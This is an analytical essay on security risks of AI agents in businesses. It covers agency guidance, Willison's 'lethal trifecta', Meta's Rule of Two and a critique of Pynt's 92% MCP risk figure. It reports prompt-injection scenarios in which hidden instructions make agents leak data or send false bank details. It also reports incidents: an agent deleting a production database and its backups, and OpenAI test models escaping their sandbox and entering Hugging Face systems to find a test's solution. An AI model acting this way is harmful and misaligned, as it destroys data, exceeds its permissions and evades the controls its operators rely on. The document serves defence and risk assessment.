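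The cloud providers had made broad access the easy choice. According to SC Magazine's *Vast majority of cloud users have cloud identities that are too permissive*, the providers' ready-made policies granted 2.5 times more permissions than the policies customers wrote themselves, and most customers chose the ready-made ones. The figures come from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which analysed more than 680,000 identities at about 200 organisations. Security Boulevard's *Palo Alto Networks Report Reveals Cloud Security Challenges* (2022) gives the analysis's best-known result, that 99% of identities had excessive permissions. Unit 42 called a permission excessive after 60 days without use, so a permission needed only for a quarterly job would count.

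Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring, has since tracked several weaknesses through data from thousands of its customers, and the trends differ widely. One weakness concerns the metadata service that gives virtual machines on Amazon's cloud, AWS, their credentials. An attacker who can trick a web application on such a machine into making a request may be able to get those credentials too. Amazon released a hardened version of the service in 2019. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* found that 7% of machines enforced it in 2022 and 21% in 2023. The share was 32% in *State of Cloud Security* (2024) and about half in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025), six years after the release. Most owners could have enforced the new version without breaking anything, since 70% of machines in 2024 had used only that version during the previous two weeks.

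Most of the progress seems to have come from replacing machines, and few owners appear to have gone back to secure their old ones. In 2024, 42% of newly launched machines enforced the hardened version, compared with 10% of those more than a year old, down from 13% a year earlier. Amazon had meanwhile made the safe setting the default on some new machines and let customers make it the default on all new ones.

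Public storage is a more doubtful success. The share of AWS storage buckets with a block on public access rose from 52% in 2022 to 79% in 2024, helped by a new default in April 2023, and then levelled off. But the share of buckets open to the public stayed at about 1.5% between 2023 and 2024. Some of those are public on purpose, but most of the new blocks were evidently applied to buckets that were already closed.

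In Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), 30% of AWS users with active long-lived keys have one more than three years old, up from 20% in 2023. The share at Google has risen from about 17% to 29%, while at Microsoft it has fallen since 2024, from about 17% to 13%. Part of the rise at AWS and Google could come from firms that moved most of their staff to single sign-on but kept old keys that were hard to replace. Datadog's customers are probably better run than most firms, as the company concedes about its 2023 sample, and the sample may change from year to year. Still, the figures suggest that Sehgal's "months if not even years" is optimistic about how long keys stay in use.

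Makers of AI services are again shipping the kind of insecure defaults that caused the earlier damage. Datadog reports that Microsoft's Azure creates its AI resources with long-lived keys already in place, and that 97% of the organisations using those resources keep that default. A safer default would probably do more to protect future agents than any campaign to clean up existing ones.

Excess permissions are harder to identify for agents than for conventional cloud programs. Cloud tools compare the permissions an identity has with those it has used and suggest removing the rest, as Tafani-Dereeper describes. This works well for a program that does the same thing every night. But the wholesaler's agent may need a table in December that it hasn't used since January, while an agent that has searched the whole shared drive will appear to need all of it. Prompt injection is also harder to address,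 because Amazon could release a hardened version of its metadata service, but nobody has an equivalent fix for prompt injection.

### Risks without an older counterpart

Supporters of the inheritance view can answer that people fall for malicious messages too. Gevers says of email that "the inbox hasn't changed, but the target has". The attack does resemble phishing, but the defence is different. If a stranger asked a clerk for the customer list, she would probably check with someone, but a language model cannot reliably tell the stranger's request from its own instructions.

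An agent can also do harm without an attacker, through a sequence of permitted actions that nobody foresaw. Suppose the sales-report agent saves its finished reports in a folder that every employee can open, and its Monday query keeps timing out. The agent copies the whole customer table into the folder, works out the totals from the copy and delivers the report on time. It had permission to read the table and write to the folder, but together these actions exposed the customer list to every employee.

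Information Age's *AI agents don’t need to break in*, an opinion article, points out that older automated accounts follow a script, so a reviewer could read the steps in advance. Employees also improvise, but they work slowly and usually know that a customer list doesn't belong in a shared folder. An agent has an employee's freedom to improvise and an automated account's speed, and firms have little experience of controlling that combination.

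Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Are Here. Security Must Be an Accelerator for AI Transformation* argues that access controls alone cannot contain agents. One of its examples is an HR agent that summarises CVs and is given a general-purpose scripting tool, which also lets it send sensitive data out. This example supports the inheritance view better than the magazine's own, because removing the scripting tool would be an ordinary use of least privilege, an established access control principle. IT Brew's *How IT pros should think of AI security risk* calls it an open question whether recent breaches by agents mark a new risk or more of a known one. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, tells IT Brew that an agent is not "rogue" merely because nobody can predict its exact sequence of steps. That seems right about blame, but a reviewer still has to approve the agent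 without knowing what steps it will take.

### Whether the remedy depends on the age of the weakness

Nandakumara's advice applies whether or not the risks are new. A firm should start with the agent that can reach data it must not lose, write down the three or four things the agent needs to do, and limit it to those. These limits contain the damage whether it starts with a hidden instruction, a stolen key or the agent's own improvisation. This is the best argument for the inheritance view, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners lean towards the same view when they treat AI security as part of ordinary cyber security.

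Goel's results are consistent with the argument but do not quite test it. He tried only a filter against prompt injection, and half the runs still leaked secrets. He did not try the same injected files with the secrets removed, in which case the agent would presumably have obeyed the instructions just as often but had nothing to leak.

The age of a weakness affects how much a repair is worth. If the wholesaler restricts access to the salary folder, it also protects itself against curious employees and stolen passwords, so it should not attribute the whole cost to the assistant. Narrowing the sales-report agent's key protects only against misuse of that key.

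Narrowing access stops helping where the job needs the dangerous permission. Suppose the wholesaler limits the database key to last week's order totals but still wants the agent to answer customers' emails. An injected instruction can no longer expose the customer list, but it could still make the agent send a customer false bank details from the firm's real address. No narrower permission prevents this, because the agent has to be able to write to customers. The firm needs to check each message before it is sent. Sehgal asks for something similar, a decision at the moment of action on whether the agent should do this, to this resource, for this task. This kind of check also has a precedent, since banks have long required a second signature on large payments. But a program can compare a payment with a numerical limit, whereas checking an email requires judging what it means.

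## How much to deploy before the controls are ready

The kitchen equipment wholesaler wants an agent to answer customers' emails now, but the only check it trusts is a clerk who reads every message before it goes out. The firm can wait for better controls, or deploy the agent and build them around it. Cyber agencies in five countries recommend something close to waiting, while Microsoft and other suppliers expect firms to deploy widely and supervise the agents as they go.

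### Keeping agents to low-risk work

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026, according to the release notice from CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency and one of the partners. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is worth doing, since dropping it may be safer than automating it. This advice amounts to a limit on how much security debt an organisation should take on. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of the guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last changed in September, keeps the limit. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the same advice.

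The agencies do not define "low-risk", but they tell operators to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. This is a better test than how routine the task seems. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an agent at PocketOS, a software company serving automotive businesses, that encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task in May and responded by deleting the production database and its backups. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone. An agent that reads only last week's order totals would pass the agencies' test as low-risk. The wholesaler's sales-report agent would have failed it in January, because its key gives access to every customer's credit terms.

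The agencies sort the dangers into five classes and illustrate each with a scenario.

| Class of risk | What can go wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | An attacker uses a procurement agent to alter contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions only once, or nothing separates one agent from the next | An attacker takes over a scheduling add-on in a customer-support agent and moves on to the agents for billing and refunds |
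| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or obeys the wrong person | An insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them |
| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents | Agents hand a muddled task back and forth until the system strains, accept invented results, and then pick a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which agent or decision caused an outcome | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and their scattered logs do not show where the error began |

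In the procurement scenario, risk builds up gradually. An organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews that access only once, at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it. Then an attacker takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and can use everything the agent has access to. The attacker alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The organisation is slow to notice because the logs show a trusted agent at work.

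The access in this scenario is as broad on the first day as on the last. The weak tool adds a way in, and its low rating was misleading because a tool that can do little by itself may still give an attacker a route to an agent that can do a great deal. The agencies count the other agents' trust among the causes, but the attacker never seems to need it, because the procurement agent can already approve payments. That trust would matter if, for example, a separate payments agent paid every invoice that the procurement agent had approved. The scenarios are illustrations, so they show how risk could build up but not how often it does.

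Limiting the agent to low-risk work would have prevented the theft, because approving payments is not low-risk. A person who had to approve each payment would probably have caught it too. Checking the agent's permissions before every action, which the agencies also recommend, would have helped much less, because the agent was allowed to approve payments.

### Controls from design to operation

The agencies recommend more than 100 practices, arranged by stage of an agent's life cycle. For the design stage, they advise developers to give each agent its own cryptographic identity and keep a register of approved agents, so that systems can refuse any agent or key not listed in it. Developers should also build in points where a person can watch, interrupt, approve or undo the agent's work.

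The agencies want teams to attack the agent in a test environment during development, and to try it with different tools, models and levels of autonomy. Developers should restrict it to an approved list of tools and stop it from changing its own privileges. They should also keep earlier versions so that an operator can go back to one that behaved well.

When an organisation deploys an agent, it should work out how an attacker might use it, isolate it from other systems, and give it little access at first. The agent should stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain, and it should not be able to alter the logs of its actions.

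Once the agent is running, operators should monitor its internal steps as well as its output, and audit changes in its privileges. They should require a person's approval for actions where a mistake would do serious damage, such as deleting important records. The agencies insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. For privileged actions, they recommend credentials that the system issues when they are needed.

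An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it introduces any agent. The organisation should apply least privilege, replace permanent keys with ones that expire when the job is complete, and have a tested incident plan. It should also use only components whose risks the owner fully understands and accepts, which few buyers of a language model could do.

About 60 of the practices concern deployment and operation, far more than a small wholesaler could carry out. This is the best argument for the low-risk limit. A firm without security engineers can't verify cryptographic proofs before every privileged call, but it can decide not to connect an agent to the payments system.

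However, the recommended practices fit awkwardly with the limit to low-risk tasks. For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend agreement among several agents plus a person's approval, which would be unnecessary if organisations kept to the limit. The agencies evidently know that many do not, because they open by observing that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Their conclusion is also softer than their introduction. There they advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature. So the agencies expect to relax the limit eventually, but they name no standard or test result that would justify doing so.

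### Deploying widely under a sponsor

One argument for managed growth is that many organisations already have agents. According to Microsoft's *Agent sprawl is the next identity sprawl*, more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies have active agents built with tools that require little or no programming, often without central oversight. Technology Record's *Why zero-trust security strategies are vital in the AI era* attributes a similar figure to data from Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. A count of companies doesn't show how many agents each one has or what those agents can reach, but it suggests that advice to wait comes too late for large companies.

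Microsoft wants each organisation to start with an inventory that records how many agents exist, who created them, what they connect to and what data they can access. Each agent then gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A named person, the human sponsor, reviews those permissions, confirms that the agent is still needed and oversees changes to it. The sponsor is meant to prevent what Microsoft calls "silent privilege accumulation". At the wholesaler the sponsor would presumably have been the sales manager, and when he left in October the firm would have had to name another or switch the agent off. Sponsors may not do these tasks well in practice, but the policy at least makes someone responsible for them.

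The opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, which argued that access controls alone cannot contain agents, calls agent sprawl "inevitable". It recommends continuously searching for agents, because a fixed list is out of date almost immediately. It also recommends a separate identity for each agent, narrow limits on what agents can do, and data rules that follow information as it passes between them. Its final recommendation is software that blocks any action that departs from an agent's purpose, even if the agent has permission for it. This is the hardest of the controls to carry out, since it takes the same judgement as checking the wholesaler's outgoing emails. The article argues that firms that build in such controls from the start can adopt agents faster.

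Microsoft sells both agents and the tools for governing them, and said it had 1.6 million security customers when it announced new products for securing agents at the 2026 RSA security conference. Many of the contributors listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Opinions* are executives of companies that sell security products or advice. The six agencies have no products to sell, but they probably lean the other way, towards caution, because a cyber agency may have to answer for a breach but isn't blamed when staff still do work by hand that an agent could do.

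Both policies require separate identities, least privilege, monitoring and a named person in charge. Microsoft reports advice from Vasu Jakkal, then head of its security business, that agent risk "shouldn't wait for a future maturity curve". This is an argument for starting on the controls early, not for deploying without them. Microsoft also warns that if an organisation cannot answer the questions in the inventory, "control does not exist". Taken literally, this means that such an organisation should add no more agents until it can answer them, but Microsoft doesn't draw that conclusion. The policies differ on whether to deploy an agent that would be useful today but needs sensitive access the firm cannot yet control.

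### What waiting costs

Waiting to deploy agents has drawbacks, even if no security team records them. In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) argue that small and medium-sized companies are short of skilled people, who spend too much of their time searching for information, copying it and documenting their work. They warn against using AI only as a writing assistant, and also against giving it autonomy before the controls are ready. Their position paper presents no new field data. The evidence they cite includes an OECD survey in which 65% of the smaller companies using generative AI reported that employees performed better. That figure is based on the companies' own judgement and covers all generative AI, most of which is simpler than an agent.

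The wholesaler can compare the cost of waiting with the expected losses from its database key. Suppose a clerk paid £25 an hour spends three hours each Monday writing the sales report, so waiting a year costs £3,900. On the earlier invented figures, the agent with the broad key has an expected loss of £22,000 a year, which makes the clerk much cheaper. With the narrow key, the expected loss is £550 a year and the agent is worth having. The broad key would be worth the risk only if the annual chance of theft were below about 2%. In this case the firm does not need to wait for the controls to mature, because the narrow key takes an afternoon to set up.

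The email agent is a harder choice. It might save the clerks far more time, but no change to a key would make it safe, so the firm could lose a lot by delaying it for long. A firm gives up the most by keeping to the low-risk limit in cases like this.

Supporters of managed growth add that a ban would not keep agents out. Infosecurity Magazine predicts that unofficial ones will appear across cloud services, employees' devices and everyday work. An employee barred from using the firm's agent could paste the customer list into a consumer service, where the firm has no log and cannot withdraw access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* tells organisations to prevent staff from sharing sensitive information with unapproved AI tools. But neither Infosecurity Magazine nor Microsoft compares firms that restrict agents with firms that encourage them. Microsoft's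 account of sprawl suggests that permission creates unmanaged agents too, since it describes companies whose staff have easy tools for building them. The six agencies' limit is also less than a ban, so a firm that follows it can still offer staff an approved agent for harmless work, which should reduce the temptation to use unapproved ones.

Security teams have a different reason to deploy AI quickly. In *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, the Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers use AI to find and exploit flaws faster, which leaves defenders less time to respond. It recommends using AI to sort alerts, choose which flaws to fix first, and find accounts without owners and excessive permissions. An AI tool of this kind might have found the wholesaler's over-broad key.

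One of its scenarios is hard to reconcile with the advice against broad access. A red team, which attacks its own organisation to find weaknesses, gives an AI model "relatively broad permissions" and data on the organisation's systems, identities and flaws. The model then works out how several minor weaknesses could combine into a serious attack. This task is sensitive because the results would be very valuable to an attacker.

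The directorate deals with this partly by separating analysis from action. It would let AI act alone only when the action is narrow, reversible and approved in advance, and would require a person to approve destructive changes such as restoring a system. This limits the damage the AI can do but doesn't protect the data it can read.

Events in July strengthened the case on both sides. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off. The models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of their test environment, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to look for the test's solution. The directorate said these test conditions do not reflect normal deployment. It called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders and repeated its advice to begin with lower-risk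 uses.

Chris Harris of the security company DTEX makes the defenders' case more bluntly in IT Brew, saying that "we have to take the risk to a certain extent" because hostile parties will. This is a good reason for a security team to use agents but a weak one for the sales department, because an attacker gains no advantage when the wholesaler's clerk writes the Monday report without an agent.

### Raising autonomy as the controls improve

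A middle course between the limit and managed growth is that autonomy should rise only as controls strengthen. The six agencies recommend this and call it progressive deployment. An organisation starts an agent with little access and close supervision, evaluates it continuously, and uses the results to decide whether to give it more or less freedom. In July the Australian Signals Directorate applied the same condition to an agent's privileges and the scope of its work. This matters because an agent's reach can grow while its autonomy stays the same, as when the wholesaler gave its agent web search in June.

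Koch and Wellbrock turn the rule into a scale of six levels. At level 0 there is no AI, and at level 1 an assistant answers questions or drafts text. At level 2 the AI prepares decisions for people, and at level 3 it uses tools with a person's approval. At level 4 an agent handles standard cases by itself under supervision and passes on the exceptions, and level 5 is full autonomy with minimal human involvement. They recommend levels 2 to 4 for smaller companies, with level 4 only after the company has stable measurements and governance. On this scale, the wholesaler's September decision moved its agent from level 3 almost to level 5, because the agent could email anybody and had no instruction to refer unusual messages to a person.

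The wholesaler could use the ladder to introduce its email agent without solving the whole problem of checking messages. At first the agent would only read customers' emails and look up their orders. It could then draft replies for a clerk to send. Later it might answer one kind of question by itself, such as when an order will arrive, while everything else still went to the clerk. A conventional program would take the date from the database, put it into a fixed template and send it to the address on the customer's file. The template would leave no place to insert false bank details, and the program could check the date and address without judging what any sentence means.

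Deciding when an agent is ready for the next level is difficult. Suppose the clerk approves 26 weekly drafts in a row without correcting one. If one draft in nine were bad, a run that long would still occur about one time in 20. The run would also be very weak evidence that the agent can resist prompt injection if nobody had tried to attack it during those six months. The wholesaler would learn more by sending hidden instructions to its own mailbox and checking whether anything improper got out.

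Even tests like this have limits. The six agencies concede that current methods of evaluating agents are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". If that is right, the middle rule would have almost no way to justify more autonomy. The best answer is to rely on controls that work whatever the model does. The wholesaler can test its email template and its block on unknown addresses like any other software, even though it can't predict what the model will write. The United Kingdom's NCSC similarly advises firms not to depend solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

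The NCSC also says that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot "understand, monitor or contain" its actions (quoted in Greenberg, *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*). Nobody fully understands why a language model takes one action rather than another, so a strict reading would rule out every agent. A more workable reading is that the organisation must know what the agent can reach, see what it does and be able to stop it.

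Organisations must also be able to reduce an agent's autonomy. Mascellino reports that the NCSC wants them to reassess regularly whether that autonomy is still proportionate to the risk they will accept, and to be able to halt the agent immediately. Reducing autonomy is harder once staff rely on it. By the time the wholesaler doubts that the agent should send mail, the sales team may have stopped checking the reports and found other work for Monday mornings. An expiry date on each grant of autonomy would help, because the autonomy would then end unless the firm decided to renew it.

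In October, the US national standards institute and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for responding when agents take actions they weren't instructed to take and undermine the controls on them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. (The document refers to AI as "super intelligence", as a recent executive order requires.) One is to confirm that the incident is contained before agents resume work, which applies the middle rule in reverse. But the guidance is mainly for developers who train and evaluate advanced models.

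TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, notes that the practices "may also apply to deployers" but fit them poorly. The NIST document treats an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, which excludes it from the definition of a control incident. Its list of things to monitor also omits the accounts and tokens through which deployed agents act. Mitiga has a commercial interest in pointing out that omission, but these gaps include the wholesaler's main worries: a hidden instruction in the mailbox and a key that grants too much access. For these, the May guidance remains more useful, along with the interim advice that the NCSC published in August and intends to replace with formal guidance.

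## Do added agents and connections multiply risk or only add to it?

A firm that follows this guidance with one agent will probably want to add more. Under the debt view, each addition makes the earlier ones more dangerous, but whether this happens depends on which risk the firm measures. The chance that an attacker gets in somewhere rises more slowly than the number of connections, while an agent's reach can grow much faster.

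### The chance of at least one break-in

Suppose each tool connection has a 2% chance of a break-in each year (an invented figure), and a break-in at one does not affect the others. A single connection then has a 98% chance of avoiding a break-in that year. The chance that ten connections all avoid one is 0.98^10, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of at least one break-in.

| Connections | Expected break-ins a year | Chance of at least one |
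|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 50 | 1 | 64% |
| 100 | 2 | 87% |

With 50 connections, the chance of at least one break-in in a year is only about 32 times as high as with one, because it can't exceed 100% and a year with three break-ins counts the same as a year with one. The expected number of break-ins rises in exact proportion to the number of connections. If each break-in costs £10,000, the expected loss is £200 a year with one connection and £10,000 a year with 50, so each connection adds £200.

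Real connections are seldom independent, because they share suppliers, keys and administrators. If all 50 run through one supplier, the firm will have incidents less often than if the connections were independent, but each will cause a far larger loss, much as at the firm whose 100 agents shared a key.

### Three ingredients of a leak

The argument that risk multiplies starts with how abilities combine within one agent. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison identifies three abilities that together let an outsider steal data by prompt injection: reading private data, taking in content that an attacker could have written, and sending information to the outside world. The theft requires all three, because the attacker needs data to steal, a way to give the agent instructions, and a way to get the data out.

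Each combination of a data source, an untrusted input and a way to send data out is a path along which data could leak. An agent with two of each has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. Doubling the connections to four of each gives 64 paths, eight times as many.

One connection can also supply more than one ingredient. A mailbox holds private correspondence and accepts messages from strangers. Willison cites a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting service, that combined all three. The kitchen equipment wholesaler's sales-report agent therefore needed only a few additions to acquire them all.

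| Month | Private data | Untrusted input | Way out | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Database | None | None | 0 |
| March | Database, mailbox | Mailbox | None, because the manager checks each message | 0 |
| June | Database, mailbox | Mailbox, web pages | None, if the search tool is restricted | 0 |
| September | Database, mailbox | Mailbox, web pages | Email | 4 |

The entry for June depends on how the search tool works, which the wholesaler may well not know. A request for a web page can carry data to whoever runs the site, so a tool that opens any address the agent writes is also a way for data to leave. The agent would then have had four paths in June and eight in September.

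The March mailbox created no leak path by itself. In September, the right to send email without approval created one by combining with the mailbox and January's database key. The same right would have created no path if the firm had given it to an agent with no mailbox and no web search. A manager who considers the September request in isolation ("may the agent email the weekly report?") will therefore see little wrong with it. The debt view depends on this kind of interaction, which is present at least for leaks through prompt injection, though a thief who steals the database key needs neither the mailbox nor the right to send.

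Researchers have repeatedly shown that such paths work. Willison lists reports against more than a dozen products since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data could leave. These were mostly demonstrations, so they are little guide to how often criminals succeed. In September 2025 Willison told *The Economist* that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this".

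### From paths to losses

Expected loss grows more slowly than the number of paths, because the 64 paths all lead to the same four data sources and an attacker who has one way out gains little from three more. Suppose each untrusted input carries a 2% annual chance of a successful hijacking, each data source would cost the firm £50,000 if stolen, and the attacker takes everything the agent can read.

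| Arrangement | Paths | Chance of a hijacking | Loss if it happens | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with two of each | 8 | 4.0% | £100,000 | About £4,000 |
| One agent with four of each | 64 | 7.8% | £200,000 | About £15,500 |
| Two separate agents with two of each | 16 | 4.0% for each agent | £100,000 for each agent | About £8,000 |

Doubling one agent's connections nearly quadruples the expected loss, because more inputs can expose more data. Putting the new connections on a second agent only doubles the loss. So an organisation's risk is roughly additive when it adds separate agents, but multiplies when it keeps adding connections to existing ones.

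The wholesaler could split its sales-report agent into three. One agent would read the database and write the report, without access to mail or web pages. Another would handle the mailbox without access to the database, and a third would search the web without access to private data. Even with an unrestricted search tool, the eight paths would fall to one, in which a hostile message makes the mail agent send out other people's correspondence. Having the mail agent go back to writing drafts for the sales manager to check would close that path too.

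The split works only while the agents don't pass text to each other. If the mail agent sends summaries to the report agent and also emails the finished report, a hidden instruction can reach the report agent in a summary and the customer list can leave in the report. The two agents then pose the same risk as a single agent doing both jobs. The six agencies' procurement scenario depends on a similar link, between a weak tool and an agent that can approve payments. The wholesaler could instead have an ordinary program count the complaints about each product and pass on only the numbers, which can't carry a hidden instruction.

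### Meta's rule for designers

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's idea into a design limit. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session. Meta labels these properties A, B and C.

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

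If the task needs all three properties, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third ingredient because it also covers actions such as placing an order.

In Meta's example, an email assistant receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The designer can remove A by limiting the assistant to mail from trusted senders, or B by running it where there is no private data. The designer can remove C by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients, or by having a person approve each message. Each choice has a drawback, and an assistant with no access to the inbox would be of little use.

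The rule counts properties, so an agent with one path breaks it just as an agent with 64 does. This seems sensible, because the first path makes the attack possible, whereas later additions only make it more likely or more damaging. A designer can also separate the properties in time. Meta allows an agent to browse the web and then open internal systems, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate before opening them. The sales-report agent's memory could defeat such an arrangement. A new session starts with a fresh context, but if the agent then reads last week's notes, it may also read an instruction that an attacker planted in them through a web page.

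According to Meta, an injected instruction has "no meaningful impact" when the agent lacks access to sensitive data or systems. That claim is too strong for the wholesaler's planned email agent. The agent could still send out false bank details without reading anything private, unless the firm counts its own email address as a sensitive system. Meta also warns that its rule won't prevent an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it.

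If models became good enough at refusing injected instructions, the number of paths would matter much less. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* covers a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in the summer of 2026, using 72 scenarios withheld from Anthropic. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's Claude models in Claude Code, a programming agent, with automatic screening of its actions turned on.

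The result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% if every attempt counts as an independent trial, or up to about 4% if each scenario counts only once. Real attackers will also look for weaknesses that the 72 scenarios missed. Willison wants more independent confirmation and still thinks the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three ingredients, usually the agent's ability to send data out. In June he welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT because it restricts outgoing requests by fixed rules instead of relying on another model's judgement.

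### Where the 92% figure comes from

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting language models to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. VentureBeat reported the best-known number on this subject, "a 92% probability of exploitation" from ten MCP connections, and said that the threat "compounds exponentially" with each addition.

Pynt (2025), which sells security for the interfaces that programs use to call one another, examined 281 popular MCP set-ups from public documentation and open-source projects. Yosef explains in *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* that its researchers checked whether each server exposed a sensitive capability, such as running code, and whether it processed input from an untrusted source. They found a sensitive capability in 72% and untrusted input in 13%, and rated the 9% with both as high risk. Pynt also gave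 risk figures for combinations of several servers, but Yosef did not disclose how he estimated them, according to *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

The formula 1 − 0.78ⁿ − 0.19ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ reproduces all five published figures. It gives the probability that n servers picked at random include both untrusted input and a sensitive capability, whether in one server or spread across two. In the formula, 0.78 is the share of servers without untrusted input, 0.19 is the share without a sensitive capability, and 0.06 is the share with neither.

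Those shares are correct only if the 72%, 13% and 9% are separate groups, which leaves 6% with neither trait. But Pynt describes the 72% as servers with at least one sensitive capability, and the 9% as servers that combine both traits. On the ordinary reading, the 9% are already part of the 72% and the 13%, so the risk figures would be much lower.

| Servers | Pynt's figure | Calculated with three separate groups | Calculated with the 9% inside the other two |
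|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | 71% | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 92% | 75% |

This calculation is the most likely source of Pynt's figures because it matches all five, though Pynt may have used a different method that happens to give the same results, or its groups may really be separate. If this is the source, 92% is the share of randomly assembled sets of ten servers that contain both ingredients. It isn't the chance of an attack, since the calculation doesn't include an attacker, a period of time or safeguards such as a user's approval. The curve climbs quickly at first and then flattens, like the chance of at least one break-in, rather than rising exponentially.

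In these figures, combining servers adds some risk beyond that of each server alone. If a set were dangerous only when a single server had both traits, a set of two would have a 17% chance of being dangerous. Anything above that comes from pairs in which one server takes in the untrusted text and the other has the sensitive capability. These pairs add 19 percentage points on Pynt's figure, but only five on the ordinary reading of its groups.

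Pynt's researchers also attacked some real set-ups, and in one of them text from a web page reached a tool that runs commands without anyone approving it. So at least some of these pairs are exploitable, though it is unclear how many. In *Hunt Them All*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to search more than 19,000 collections of MCP server code and found that only 4.1% of the flaws it identified were exploitable. They were looking for faults in code rather than dangerous combinations, so the 4.1% rate can't be applied to Pynt's figures, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating a suspicious feature as a working attack.

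### Debt as a stock and running costs as a flow

*Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, May 2026) expresses the debt metaphor in equations. Hydari and Ramasubbu work at the University of Pittsburgh, and Iqbal works at the company Ejento AI. They treat debt as a stock of shortcuts that make an agent harder to change, test or control, and that builds up over time until somebody reduces it. They separate this debt from the running costs of monitoring, retries, human review and security checks, which continue for as long as the agent runs. They call these costs the "stochastic tax" because an agent may act differently each time it receives the same request.

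These costs would continue even if the organisation had no debt, so Hydari and colleagues call them a tax rather than "interest", which ends when a loan is repaid. In their invented example of an agent that processes 10,000 invoices a month, the tax is $0.69 per invoice with no debt and $1.34 with the maximum debt.

They score six kinds of debt between 0 and 1, covering prompts, tools, memory, the order in which agents work, monitoring, and dependence on a supplier. Equation 2 gives the score for one kind of debt, d, in the next period:

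next d = (1 − φR) × d + αXQ(1 − G) + ζVE

The first term is the old debt that remains after repairs. R is the repair effort, and φ converts it into the share of debt removed. The middle term is new debt from the organisation's own changes. It rises with the pressure to make changes (X) and the share of changes that are quick patches (Q), and falls as governance (G) improves. The last term is debt from a supplier's changes to its model or software (V), to the extent that the organisation is exposed to them (E). The factors α and ζ set the scale, and the result stays between 0 and 1.

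Suppose the wholesaler scores its tool debt at 0.30 (all values here are invented). If α is 0.3, X is 0.6, Q is 0.5 and G is only 0.1, the wholesaler's own changes add 0.081 each period. If ζ is 0.1 and V and E are both 0.4, suppliers' changes add another 0.016, for a total of 0.097.

| Period | Debt if the firm clears 10% each period | Debt if it clears 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.30 |
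| 1 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Long run | 0.97 | 0.32 |

The debt settles at the level where the firm clears as much each period as it adds. If a firm adds 0.097 a period, its debt settles at 0.97 if it clears 10% of the stock each period, and at about 0.32 if it clears 30%. A firm that repairs too little can therefore end up with three times the debt of another that takes the same shortcuts. Better governance would also help. If the wholesaler raised G from 0.1 to 0.6, it would add only 0.052 a period, and its debt would settle at 0.52 even with 10% clearance.

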